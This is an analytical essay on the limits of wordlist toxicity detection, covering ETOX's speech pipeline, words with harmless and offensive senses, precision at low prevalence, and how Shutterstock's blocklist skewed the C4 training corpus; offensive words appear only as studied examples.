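ETOX works only on text. *SeamlessM4T* applies it to speech by first running a speech recognition program and then matching the transcript against the list. The paper calls this combination ASR-ETOX, where ASR stands for "automatic speech recognition". The verdict therefore depends on how the program spells the words in the transcript.

A toxic word can go undetected if it is misspelled. In Catalan, the speech recogniser usually wrote "merda" ("shit") as "mereda", which isn't on the list. The researchers suspected that such errors explained why their system seemed to add less toxicity when it spoke its translations than when it wrote them. On one set of English sentences, the rate of added toxicity was 0.13% for speech and 0.19% for text. When the researchers compared the detected words by hand, they found only minor differences between the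 words in speech and text. The lower rate for speech is therefore weak evidence that the spoken translations were less toxic.

Transcription can also create a toxic word. In a Catalan translation of "upper-class mom" from the MinTox study, the recogniser joined "mamà" ("mum") to the following "d", producing "mamada", a crude term for oral sex. Occasionally, transcription helps detection instead. In another example, ETOX missed "imbecil", which lacked its accent in the written translation, but flagged the word when the recogniser spelled it correctly as "imbècil" in its transcript of the spoken version.

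These examples involve one or two wrong letters, but recognisers can do much worse with accents that are rare in their training data. Ortega, Ahmad and Chen (2024), in *Nollywood*, tested two recognisers on Nigerian English. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, and can exceed 100% if the program adds enough words. On a Nigerian film, the rates were 124% for Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, and 231% for a model called XLS-R. On a collection of Nigerian English recordings, they were 94% for Whisper and 40% for XLS-R, even though the researchers had trained XLS-R further on 22 hours of similar recordings. Whisper often misidentified the language and wrote the English dialogue in Arabic or Devanagari script, where an English wordlist would find no matches.

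Ortega and colleagues avoided this problem in their own toxicity comparison by running ETOX on transcripts of the films. The Nigerian film scored 2.08% and an American one 3.35%. Two films are too few to compare two countries' cinema. The English list also largely reflects American usage, so it may have missed Nigerian insults.

When ASR-ETOX fails, the score doesn't show which part was responsible. *Seamless* (2023), Meta's report on the next version of its translation system, tested ASR-ETOX on recordings that native speakers had labelled. It caught 46% of the toxic Russian recordings, but none of the 140 in Mandarin or the 15 in Thai. The recogniser may have misspelled the toxic words, the program may have divided the text badly, or the lists may have lacked the right entries. Meta's researchers also trained a classifier that works directly on the audio, partly because transcription quality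 varies so much between languages and partly because a transcript leaves out tone of voice.

### What a visible rule is worth

When ETOX flags written text, it reports the list entries it found, so a user who disagrees with a flag can edit the list and know exactly which verdicts will change. With most learned classifiers, correcting one kind of mistake requires finding new examples and retraining the model, which may change other verdicts too.

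Matching also needs no expensive hardware. If the longest entries have three words, an efficient program can check a 20-word sentence by looking up its 20 single words, 19 pairs and 18 triples, a total of 57 lookups, instead of trying every entry in turn. This takes about as long with 6,078 entries as with 36. *Negative words can be harmful* calls wordlists "fundamentally problematic" but concedes that they are convenient for someone who has to analyse trillions of words. ASR-ETOX loses most of this advantage because its speech recogniser is a large trained model.

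Costa-jussà and colleagues also argue that a transparent classifier makes it harder to cover up biases. Ortega and colleagues' stronger version of the argument, that transparency reduces the possibility of encoding biases, doesn't follow. Anyone who opens Shutterstock's list can see "queer" on it, but a filter that uses the list will still remove harmless pages about queer people. Costa-jussà and colleagues warn that omissions, translation errors and words with several meanings can make a wordlist biased.

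Their own, weaker claim is more plausible, though how much it helps depends on the entry. In the MinTox study, ETOX wrongly flagged the Spanish words "vegas" and "rule", which the annotators thought should never count as toxic. Anyone who sees these entries in the results can delete them and lose nothing. ETOX also flagged harmless uses of "cachondo" ("horny"), which can be offensive in other contexts. Deleting it, like deleting "prick", would let the offensive uses through. ETOX can accurately report that "prick" triggered the flag on the nurse's sentence, but that doesn't make the flag correct.

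Transparency also helps much less with missed toxicity. The program reports which entry caused a false alarm, but it reported nothing for "burro" and "шлюхами". People found those words only by reading translations that the program had not flagged.

The person reviewing a match has to know the language to judge whether the verdict is right. If ETOX flags a sentence because it contains "печка", the match fully explains the verdict, but an English-speaking engineer can't tell from it whether the word is used as a slur or means "stove". The Toxicity-200 entry doesn't record which meaning the translator had in mind, so the engineer needs a dictionary or a Bulgarian speaker.

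## Why a match cannot separate the senses of a word

*SeamlessM4T* attributes most false alarms in wordlist detection to two causes: text is split into words poorly, and some entries are toxic only in some contexts. Better software could in principle remove the first cause but not the second, because "prick" is spelled the same in an insult and in a clinic, and a program that checks only for the word doesn't use the context that distinguishes them.

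### The fewest errors a list can make

Suppose a sentence contains a word w, and no other word in it is on the list. The program flags the sentence if w is on the list and lets it through otherwise. Changing the surrounding words makes no difference unless one of the new words is on the list.

Now take n sentences of this sort, of which a share p are toxic. With w on the list, the program flags all n, including the (1 − p)n harmless ones. With w left out, it misses the pn toxic ones. Those are the only two choices, so the fewest errors that a wordlist can make on these sentences is

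n × min(p, 1 − p).

Flagging some of the sentences at random wouldn't help. If the program flags each one with probability q, it makes n[q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p] errors on average. This is linear in q, so it is lowest when the program either never flags (q = 0) or always flags (q = 1).

The table covers two invented forums, each with 1,000 uses of "prick". Insults make up 30% of the uses on the first forum and 90% on the second. The last column shows the results for a reader who looks at the whole sentence and is right 90% of the time.

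| Share of uses that are toxic | Errors with "prick" listed | Errors with it left out | Reader's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700 false flags | 300 misses | 100 |
| 90% | 100 false flags | 900 misses | 100 |

On the first forum, the list makes fewer errors if it leaves out "prick", but it still makes three times as many as the reader. On the second, it makes fewer errors if it includes the word, and it then does as well as the reader. If more than 90% of the uses were insults, the list would do better than the reader, which is why there is little to gain from studying the context of "asshole". Reading the sentence helps most when half the uses are toxic, because the list then makes 500 errors whether or not it includes the word.

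This treats a false flag and a miss as equally bad. If a miss is b times as bad as a false flag, listing the word is right whenever p is greater than 1 / (1 + b). If b is 4, the threshold is 20%, and "prick" belongs on the list for the first forum even though 700 of its 1,000 flags would be wrong.

The value of p can differ this much in real text. Costa-jussà and colleagues used one Kinyarwanda list to check two sets of translations from the same system. The first set came from short template sentences about people, such as "I am a disabled parent", and 94% of its 5,264 flagged translations were toxic. The second came from the formal sentences of FLORES-200, a standard test of translation quality, and only 4 of its 23 flagged translations were toxic. The second figure is imprecise because so few translations were flagged, and different entries may have caused the flags in the two sets. Even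 so, an entry that is useful for one kind of text may do more harm than good in another.

Dinu, Iordache and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Exploration of Pejorative Language in Social Media*, came close to measuring the minimum directly. They took 944 pairs of a tweet and an ambiguous word, covering 23 English words, and labelled whether each tweet used the word in a derogatory sense. Their baseline gave every use of a word that word's more common label, which is the best a list can do, and it was right about 68% of the time on average. The best model that used the rest of the tweet was right 82% of the time. The gap might be smaller in ordinary tweets, because they balanced their sample between hateful, offensive and inoffensive tweets, which tends to push p towards a half.

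People can usually tell the senses apart, but not always. Dinu and colleagues' linguists reached an agreement of 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha. In *PejorativITy* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024), six annotators labelling Italian insults for women reached an alpha of only 0.53, even with guidelines, on the 50 tweets that had caused the most debate in a pilot study. In one tweet, someone wrote that they didn't want a "cagna" because they already had a dog. The word can mean either a female dog or "bitch", and the tweet doesn't make clear which is meant.

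The argument also applies to whole messages. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026) studied chat from the online game World of Tanks, where a typical message has two to four words. It found 340 messages that occurred repeatedly with conflicting labels, and the copies made up 17% of the training data. Some of the conflicts must be annotators' mistakes, but others may depend on who was speaking to whom. A program that sees only the message has to give every copy the same label, however well it handles language.

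### How a word comes to have a harmless and an offensive sense

Some ambiguous words are unrelated words that share a spelling. "Nonce" is a cryptographer's term for a single-use number, and British slang for a child sex offender. Persian spelling allows many more such pairs because the script normally leaves out short vowels. The letters کس can stand for *kas*, "person", or *kos*, a vulgar word for the female genitals. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a Persian test set for language models, has a category for words with one offensive and one harmless meaning, and another for words that can become offensive depending on how people write or pronounce them in colloquial Persian. Pairs like *kas* and *kos* may also have caused ETOX to flag some of the 427 harmless Persian translations it flagged.

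In many languages, many insults come from words for animals and body parts. In De Mauro's list of Italian "words to hurt", 10% of the entries are in the animal category and another 10% are in the two categories for genitals, according to Bassignana and colleagues. Muti and colleagues' 24 ambiguous Italian words include a dozen animals, among them "gallina" (a hen, or a stupid woman), "civetta" (an owl, or a tease) and "cozza" (a mussel, or an ugly or clingy woman). The French "chatte" is a female cat and a vulgar word for the female genitals, and the Romanian "cioara" is a crow and a slur for people of colour. Some words are ambiguous in more than one way, such as the Italian "balena", which is a whale, an insult for a fat woman and a form of a verb meaning "to flash".

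Other everyday words become derogatory through a comparison or a stereotype. "Trash" is an English example, and Muti and colleagues list the Italian words for "toilet", which can mean an ugly woman, and "farmer", which can mean an ignorant one. They also list "bambola" (doll), which is difficult to classify because people often mean it as a compliment. In the pilot study, men tended to see such compliments as harmless, but the final guidelines counted them as derogatory because they objectify women.

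A word may also be harmless in one language or dialect and offensive in another. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) gives the example of "fag", an ordinary word for a cigarette in British English and a slur in American English. Separate lists for each language handle most differences between languages, except in names, borrowed words and sentences that mix languages. They do not handle differences within a language. The Spanish list in Toxicity-200 contains "orto", which Costa-jussà and colleagues thought should never count as toxic, but in Argentina it is a vulgar word for the backside. The translator who included it and the annotators who objected may both have been right, since they could have had different countries in mind.

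A word with two senses in the dictionary won't necessarily cause errors. Muti and colleagues searched Twitter for candidate words and rejected 14, including "scrofa" (sow) and "principessa" (princess), because people there used them in only one way. On Twitter, p for each of these words is close to 0 or 1, so a list can classify them almost perfectly. A list for a pig farmers' site might have to treat "scrofa" the opposite way.

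### Longer entries

The Toxicity-200 template advised translators to replace an ambiguous word with less ambiguous phrases of up to three words. Matching these phrases can produce fewer errors than is possible by matching the word alone, because a phrase includes a little of the context.

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 uses of "prick" on the first forum are in the phrase "you prick", and 145 of these are insults. The other 850 uses then contain the remaining 155 insults. A list with "you prick" but not "prick" makes 5 false flags and 155 misses, or 160 errors instead of 300. A phrase divides the uses of a word into groups, each with its own p, and the list's makers can choose the better verdict for each group. This can't raise the minimum number of errors, since they could always give every group the same verdict.

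A phrase on a wordlist matches only when its words are next to each other, so "you prick" misses "you absolute prick" and "you little prick", as well as a tenant's "My landlord is a prick". The list's makers could add "is a prick", but then the program would flag a nurse who says "All you'll feel is a prick". Even "you prick" would match a recipe that says "Before baking, you prick the potatoes with a fork". Three words are often not enough to tell the senses apart, and longer phrases each catch very little.

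Listing phrases also takes more work in languages with many word endings. A Polish insult made of an adjective and a noun changes with seven cases and two numbers, so a complete list may need up to 14 forms of one phrase, or twice as many if people use both word orders. Toxicity-200 already lacks some forms of single words.

A rule can be more flexible than a fixed phrase. Guragain and colleagues' program checks the words anywhere before a toxic word. If it finds "you", it treats the message as an insult. Otherwise, it treats the message as harmless if it finds "I", as swearing about the game if it finds the name of a tank or a map, and as harmless if it finds none of these. A similar check lets it distinguish "kill that Tiger", a request to destroy a tank, from "kill yourself". The program applies these rules only to the roughly 6% of messages on which two learned classifiers disagree.

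The rules allow other words between "you" and "prick", so they would catch "you absolute prick". But they would wrongly label the nurse's "You should feel nothing but a small prick" an insult because "you" comes before "prick", and the tenant's "My landlord is a prick" harmless because it has no "you". Testing rules for very short game messages on longer sentences is a little unfair, but position is clearly a poor substitute for meaning. Guragain and colleagues warn that their rules can't identify an unstated target or handle languages in which speakers often leave out pronouns.

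### Weights and tiers

Giving each listed word a weight does not separate its senses, because the word has the same weight in every sentence. A list might give "asshole" a weight of 0.9 and "prick" a weight of 0.3, and the program could add up the weights in each sentence and flag any total above a threshold. The tenant's and the nurse's sentences would then both score 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would flag neither, a threshold of 0.2 would flag both, and no threshold would flag only one.

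Weights are still useful for comparing different words. Moderators who have time to check only half of their queue can start with comments containing "asshole" and leave those containing "prick" until later. Weights can also be combined, so that a comment with both "prick" and "idiot" passes a threshold that "prick" alone does not reach. The program then uses some context, but only the words that are also on the list.

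Existing weights, such as the scores in a revised version of the Italian HurtLex, measure how offensive a word is, but predicting false alarms requires knowing how often it is offensive. The word the Dudley councillor used for a meatball would score near the top of any scale of offensiveness, although practically every use of it on a Black Country menu is harmless. A program that ranked its matches by severity would therefore rank the menu first.

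Another approach is to divide a list into tiers, like the conservative and inclusive versions of HurtLex. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of detection methods, notes that a narrow lexicon can be highly precise, although it will miss hate speech that contains none of its slurs.

HurtLex's tiers sort senses, but a program matches spellings. "Finocchio" means fennel but also has an offensive sense, so it belongs in the conservative version, and a program using that version would flag recipes for fennel. "Gallina" is an insult only as a metaphor, so it belongs in the inclusive version, and a program using the conservative one would miss the insult. The boundary between the tiers is also uncertain. Bassignana and colleagues' experts disagreed about 39% of senses, and a quarter of those disagreements were over whether a sense was offensive or merely negative, so about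 one sense in ten had a disputed place in the conservative version.

Tiers are most useful when a program treats them differently. For example, it could hide anything that matches the strict tier and send other matches to a person or to a model that classifies which sense of the word is meant.

### A list for each kind of text

Since p depends on the text, a list made for one site can be much better than a general one. Guragain and colleagues used the labelled game chat to count how often each word occurred in each class of message. Their program treats a word as a strong sign of a serious class, such as threats or hate, only if at least 80% of the messages containing it were in that class. In effect, they measured p and set a threshold for it. By the formula for errors that are not equally bad, this threshold is right if a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, which fits the team's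 aim of not escalating harmless messages.

They required only five messages per word, which makes some of the estimates unreliable. If half of a word's uses are toxic, there is a 19% chance that at least four of the first five will be. Such a word would pass the test by luck, and with thousands of words in the vocabulary, this could happen many times.

There is some evidence that general ideas of toxicity work badly in this game. The team tried toxic-bert, a model trained to detect toxicity in ordinary online comments, and it classified 75% of the test messages correctly. About 81% of the game's messages are harmless, so a program that labeled every message harmless would have scored higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team retrained only toxic-bert's final layers. But players constantly write "kill" and "destroy" about tanks, and a general wordlist containing those words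 would also misclassify these harmless messages.

The main drawback of a separate list for each kind of text is that someone has to label examples of that text. Most of the 200 languages in Toxicity-200 have few or no labelled examples. The list's makers can measure p to find out which choice is better, but even the better choice produces at least the minimum number of errors.

### When a word acquires a new sense

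Someone compiling an English list in 1990 would have had no reason to include "karen". Someone who includes it now will flag a lot of women called Karen. For HALTT, Franzese and colleagues looked for English words that had become insults while keeping an older, harmless meaning. They narrowed down their candidates in several steps:

| Test | Words left |
|---|---|
| In at least one of nine existing lists | 21,263 |
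| Singular form, four letters or more, full Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Both an offensive and a neutral sense, no more than 30 definitions, neither too rare nor too common in old and modern text | 2,503 |
| Both offensive and inoffensive according to a language model that saw only the definitions | 522 |
| Offensive in one period but not the other, according to two further models | 23 |
| Passed a check by hand | 19 |

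The researchers hid the word itself from the first model because they worried that it would judge a familiar slur by its modern reputation. The model kept 2,427 of the 2,503 words when they gave it two worked examples and quotations showing the words in use, but only 522 when they gave it the definitions alone.

The researchers next asked two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, to play both a linguist from the early twentieth century and a modern specialist in online abuse. A word qualified if the model called it hateful in only one of the two roles. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, and runs of different models about 5%, so the researchers ran each model ten times, pooled its answers, and kept the 23 words that both models had found.

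This is better evidence than the low agreement suggests. Over ten runs, one model found 48 words and the other 36, with 23 in common. Two random selections of those sizes from 522 words would share about three. However, 38 words were found by only one model, and some of them may well be genuine. The researchers were also reassured that the 23 included all five words they had chosen in advance as controls. But one control was "snowflake", which the instructions for the early linguist already described as not offensive, so recovering that word proves little.

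The final check removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan". The 19 remaining words have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. Some became insults through metaphor, like "snowflake", "swine" and "tart". Others began as names or jobs, like "karen" and "wench", or as plain descriptions, like "inbred".

To show that the words were in use in both periods, Franzese and colleagues counted them in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024. "Snowflake" occurred 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the posts, and "swine" 37,265 and 237 times. "Shill" was more frequent in the posts, with 1,115 occurrences against 338. These figures can't by themselves confirm that the old senses have survived, as the researchers say they do, because they count spellings, exactly as a wordlist does. Most of the modern posts also come from extremist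 forums, where "snowflake" probably seldom refers to snow. The counts omit "ratchet" and give a figure for "knocker" where the lexicon has "knacker".

The stronger evidence comes from the final check, in which the researchers read the dictionary definitions and up to ten examples of each word from each period. People also very likely still use "curry" for food. HALTT doesn't show how often each sense occurs. "Knacker" has eight neutral senses and two derogatory ones, but this doesn't mean that 80% of its uses are harmless. The makers of a wordlist need to know how often each sense is currently used on their own site.

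All 19 words moved from harmless to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because old newspapers seldom printed insults and there is no large collection of hate speech from before the internet. Words can also become less negative. "Nice" once meant "foolish", and "queer" has lost much of its force as a slur, partly because the people it targeted have reclaimed it. A list that nobody updates will keep flagging such a word after most of its uses have become harmless.

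Nineteen words are too few to estimate how many entries in a list of thousands have changed in this way. The four-letter minimum excluded "ass", and "prick" is also not among the 19. The set is more useful for testing a moderation system. A team could take sentences with "curry" and "snowflake" used literally and count how many its system flags, as Franzese and colleagues suggest. A system that flags any match with a wordlist containing both words would flag all of these sentences.

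## How often the lists are wrong

People have to read the sentences a wordlist flags to find out how many of the flags are mistakes. Costa-jussà and colleagues did this for ETOX with translations of HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences about people. Each sentence combines a template, a noun and one of nearly 600 descriptions, as in "I am a disabled parent." ETOX flagged none of the English sentences, so the translation system had probably added any toxic word that appeared in a translation.

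### Native speakers check the flags

For each output language, a native-speaking linguist read every flagged translation and marked whether the listed word was toxic in that sentence. The researchers did the same for translations of the formal sentences in FLORES-200.

| Output language | HolisticBias: flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share wrong | FLORES-200: flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
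| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 | – |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% | 23 | 19 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% | 9 | 9 |
| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 29 | 59.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |
| Total | 14,190 | 815 | 5.7% | 37 | 32 |

Costa-jussà and colleagues say that the share of wrong flags on HolisticBias was below 1% in five languages. One of them, Traditional Chinese, had no flags to check, so the rate was measured in only four.

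The Spanish result, 0 out of 1,827, is less impressive than it sounds because the flags are not independent. Each description appears in about 780 sentences, so a single mistranslation can cause hundreds of flags. Mistranslations of "queer" alone produced 218 similar toxic sentences in French, about a quarter of the French flags, and 374 in Kinyarwanda. The linguists therefore often judged the same word in nearly the same sentence.

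The Simplified Chinese figure is based on only 49 flags, so the true share of wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 72%, even if the flags were independent. That share can also be misleading on its own. ETOX wrongly flagged about one Chinese translation in 16,000, compared with one in 1,100 for Persian. The Chinese list has a higher share of wrong flags only because it found so little real toxicity.

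The instructions also required the linguists to accept an entry like "fucking" as toxic in any context, so a flag could be wrong only if the entry was context-dependent and the sentence used it harmlessly. The results therefore measure how often ETOX picked up the wrong sense of a word, not how often a reader would object to a flag for another reason, such as the word being too mild. The linguists were colleagues of the researchers, and each language had only one judge, so the study couldn't measure how often two native speakers would have disagreed.

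### Why rare toxicity makes flags less reliable

On FLORES-200, 32 of the 37 flags (86%) were wrong, compared with 5.7% on HolisticBias. One reason is that formal prose contains very little toxicity.

Suppose that a share π of N sentences is toxic. This share is called the prevalence. A classifier with recall r correctly flags rπN sentences. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − π)N harmless ones. Its precision is therefore:

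precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The formula depends on the prevalence of toxic sentences, π, but not on the number of sentences. It is easier to use as odds. The odds that a flag is correct are the odds that a random sentence is toxic, π / (1 − π), multiplied by r / f. A classifier with a recall (r) of 80% and a false positive rate (f) of 0.5% multiplies the odds by 160. If one sentence in 1,000 is toxic, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to only about 1 to 6.

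| Share of sentences that are toxic | Precision with r = 80%, f = 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 2% |

Prevalence accounts for only a small part of the FLORES-200 result. Kinyarwanda has the most flags in both tests, so it is the best language to check. On HolisticBias, ETOX correctly flagged about 1% of the Kinyarwanda translations and wrongly flagged 0.07%. On the roughly 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences used in the test, it made 4 correct flags (0.4%) and 19 wrong ones (1.9%). If wrong flags had stayed at 0.07%, the drop in correct flags from 1% to 0.4% would have reduced precision from 94% to about 85%. Precision instead fell to 17%, mainly because wrong flags were nearly 30 times as common.

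The difference is probably due to vocabulary. HolisticBias repeats the same few templates, nouns and descriptions, and a listed word with a harmless sense won't cause errors if none of them requires it. The FLORES-200 sentences cover many more subjects, so words for animals, body parts and household objects are more likely to appear. With 4 correct flags and 19 wrong ones, the exact ratio is uncertain, but a factor of 30 is too large to be due to chance.

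A list's false positive rate on one kind of text may not hold for another, even after adjusting for how common toxicity is in each. When toxicity is rare, a list's flags can still be reliable if its false positive rate is close to zero. The Catalan translations of HolisticBias contained little toxicity, yet all 158 flags were correct.

### Why the low miss rates say little

Costa-jussà and colleagues also report false negative rates below 3% in every language. These rates exclude insults that were missing from the list entirely, because their linguists could report only missing forms of listed words.

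The figures would be a poor guide to recall even without this restriction. A false negative rate is normally the share of toxic sentences that a classifier misses, but here the researchers divided the misses by the number of sampled unflagged sentences. When toxicity is rare, misses can be a small share of the unflagged sentences but a large share of the toxic ones. In the French sample, the linguists found misses in 8 of 276 unflagged sentences, or 2.9%. If that rate held for all 472,093 unflagged French translations, ETOX would have missed about 13,700 toxic sentences and caught 897, for a recall of 6%.

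The real recall was probably much higher, because the researchers deliberately sampled from the templates, nouns and topics most likely to produce toxic translations. But finding no misses in a sample of 271 Spanish translations is also weak evidence of high recall, since it is statistically compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. At that rate, the wordlist would have missed roughly 5,000 sentences across the whole set, compared with the 1,827 it caught.

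### Which entries cause the mistakes

A list's overall precision hides large differences between its entries. In an appendix to *MuTox*, Costa-jussà and colleagues calculated the precision of individual Toxicity-200 entries on their labelled English and Spanish recordings.

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that matched | 110 | 187 |
| Entries with precision above 0.4 | 59 | 110 |
| Among the best | Forms of "fuck" and "shit" | "Mierda" (shit), forms of "joder" (fuck) |
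| Among the worst | Forms of "stupid" and "fool" | Forms of "tonto" (silly) and "maldito" (damned) |

The researchers call a precision above 0.4 reasonable. That is a generous standard, because an entry with a precision of 0.4 is wrong three times out of five. Even so, 51 English entries and 77 Spanish entries did not meet it.

In English, forms of "fuck" and "shit" matched often, had a precision above 0.8, and accounted for a good part of the toxicity that ETOX found. Slurs were precise too, but each caught few of the toxic recordings. "Stupid" and "fool" caused the most false positives because they matched often and those matches were usually wrong. In Spanish, no small group of words accounted for as much of the toxicity found, so shortening the list would lose more of what it catches than in English.

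These figures probably overstate the lists' precision. The researchers used Detoxify, an open-source learned classifier, to choose recordings that were likely to be toxic, and the annotators confirmed toxicity in 16% of the English recordings and 19% of the Spanish ones. Ordinary conversation presumably contains less toxicity, so by the formula above the same entries would be less precise there.

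"Stupid" fails for a different reason from "prick". It means much the same in "You're stupid" and "That was a stupid thing to do", so the match usually picks up the right sense, but people disagree about whether the word is harsh enough to be toxic. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that native speakers often find such insults too mild to count. Their guidelines also excluded hostility towards things, so "this stupid printer" isn't toxic under them.

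Some entries combine both problems. "Fool" is an insult but also a verb meaning "to deceive", and "maldito" can literally mean "cursed".

A moderator who thinks "stupid" is too mild can delete it from the list and lose only unwanted flags. Deleting "prick" would also lose flags the moderator wants, because the word is an insult in some contexts and harmless in others. The moderator can't tell from precision alone which of these two problems an entry has.

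The distinction also helps explain why the Spanish list had no wrong flags out of 1,827 on HolisticBias but 77 poor entries on the recordings. The first group of linguists judged whether a word had its toxic meaning, and the second judged whether the recording was toxic. The two tests also matched different words, so their results don't contradict each other. A better test would check, for every flag, both which sense the word has and whether that use is bad enough to count.

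### Tweets gathered with Hatebase

The definition of toxicity can change the result even more when the list is meant to find hate speech. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase and collected 85.4 million tweets from the people who had used those terms. They randomly sampled about 25,000 of the tweets that contained Hatebase terms. At least three crowd workers labelled each sampled tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told the workers that a word alone, however offensive, did not make a tweet hate speech.

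| Label | Majority of workers | All workers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive, not hate speech | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

The majority shares add up to slightly less than 98%, and the few tweets without a majority label explain only part of the gap.

The list's precision is 5% for hate speech and about 81% for offensive language of any kind. Most of its apparent errors therefore come from using a list of offensive words to find hate speech, which is a narrower category. Davidson and colleagues give examples such as people quoting rap lyrics and teenagers using homophobic slurs while playing video games.

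The remaining 16.6% are wrong on either definition. Some of these tweets matched because Hatebase included words such as "charlie" and "bird", which people rarely use hatefully. Others used words like "gay" and "queer" approvingly. Workers also mislabelled some tweets, including one that called for a boycott of the "racist 'redskins'", which they marked as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed these tweets. The study does not measure recall, because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term.

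Davidson and colleagues concluded that anyone who must use a list should prefer a short, precise one to a long one that catches more, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase. This is sensible advice, but a short list can still contain strange entries. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the shortened list on web pages, and its five most frequent matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". "Married to" is not offensive in itself, and may have got onto the list because it appeared in a few hateful tweets. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested only text that mentioned named people, where marriages are a common subject.

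### What a blocklist removed from C4

A false alarm does more harm when one match removes a whole page. Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from English web pages to train their T5 language model. They started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and discarded every page that contained any word from Shutterstock's "Dirty, Naughty" list.

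Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist to see what it had removed. Their version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), while the filtered version had 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list had therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text.

The removed pages were long, with an average of about 1,400 tokens, against 430 for the pages that remained. This is what one should expect from a rule that needs only one match. If each word has a probability q of being a harmless use of a listed word, and the words are independent, the probability of removing a harmless page of L words is

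1 − (1 − q)^L

If one in every 20,000 words of harmless text is on the list, a filter that removes any page containing a listed word will remove about 2% of harmless 400-word pages and 22% of harmless 5,000-word pages. These figures are approximate because words cluster by subject in real text, but they show why a rule that works tolerably on sentences can be much too harsh on long articles.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the other 69% of removals may have been justified, because some clusters contained hate speech and a page about politics can be abusive. But a substantial part of the removed text was on subjects that a language model's training data ought to cover.

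The researchers next used 22 search patterns for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion to test whether pages containing those words were removed more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal. They also read a random sample of 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these pages discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the removals in this small sample were therefore presumably ones the list's users wanted.

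The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model based on 60 million tweets and American census data:

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07% of the pages in C4 were in African American English. The list contains a reclaimed form of the n-word that many Black speakers use without offence, which must explain some of the gap between 42% and 6.2%. The dialect model may explain some of it too. It classifies dialect by vocabulary, so slang that is also on the list could make it more likely to label a page as African American English. The gap is very large, but it doesn't directly measure what happened to Black authors.

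Filtering also affected T5's vocabulary. Its developers took the English vocabulary from the filtered text, so the model has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build collections of web text. They argued that models trained on the filtered text would work badly for people whose writing had been filtered out. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the filter.

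### What corpus builders do now

Shutterstock's list is still in use. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IIS used its German and English versions to filter web pages for ELMOD, a language model small enough to run on a phone (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026, *From Data to Device*). They wanted to keep pages with only an isolated swear word, so they removed a page only if listed words made up more than 0.5% of it. On one Common Crawl snapshot, this removed 33,421 of 3.68 million pages, or 0.9%.

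That is far below C4's 8%, although the comparison is rough because the ELMOD pages were in German and an earlier step had already removed pages from known adult sites. The ratio helps long pages, since a 2,000-word article can now contain ten listed words and still be kept. But a single match still removes a page with fewer than 200 words, such as a short note about a sex education class, just as it did in C4.

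Stranisci and Hardmeier compared Shutterstock's original list with other filters on web text from August 2024. They counted how many mentions of identifiable people each filter removed. Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Perspective removed about 0.1% of each.

Nobody checked whether the removed sentences were harmful, so these figures are not error rates. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, so part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography, which many developers would want to remove. But "dick" was among the list's most frequent matches, and in sentences about named people, some of those matches were presumably the name Dick.

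Other developers now use learned classifiers instead. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes classifiers that score pages for toxicity in nine languages, and a filter that removes the highest-scoring 5% of pages in each language. Removing a fixed share makes the amount of lost text predictable but limits precision. If only 1% of the pages in a language are toxic, at least four-fifths of the removed pages must be harmless, even if the classifier ranks every page perfectly. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic pages stay in.

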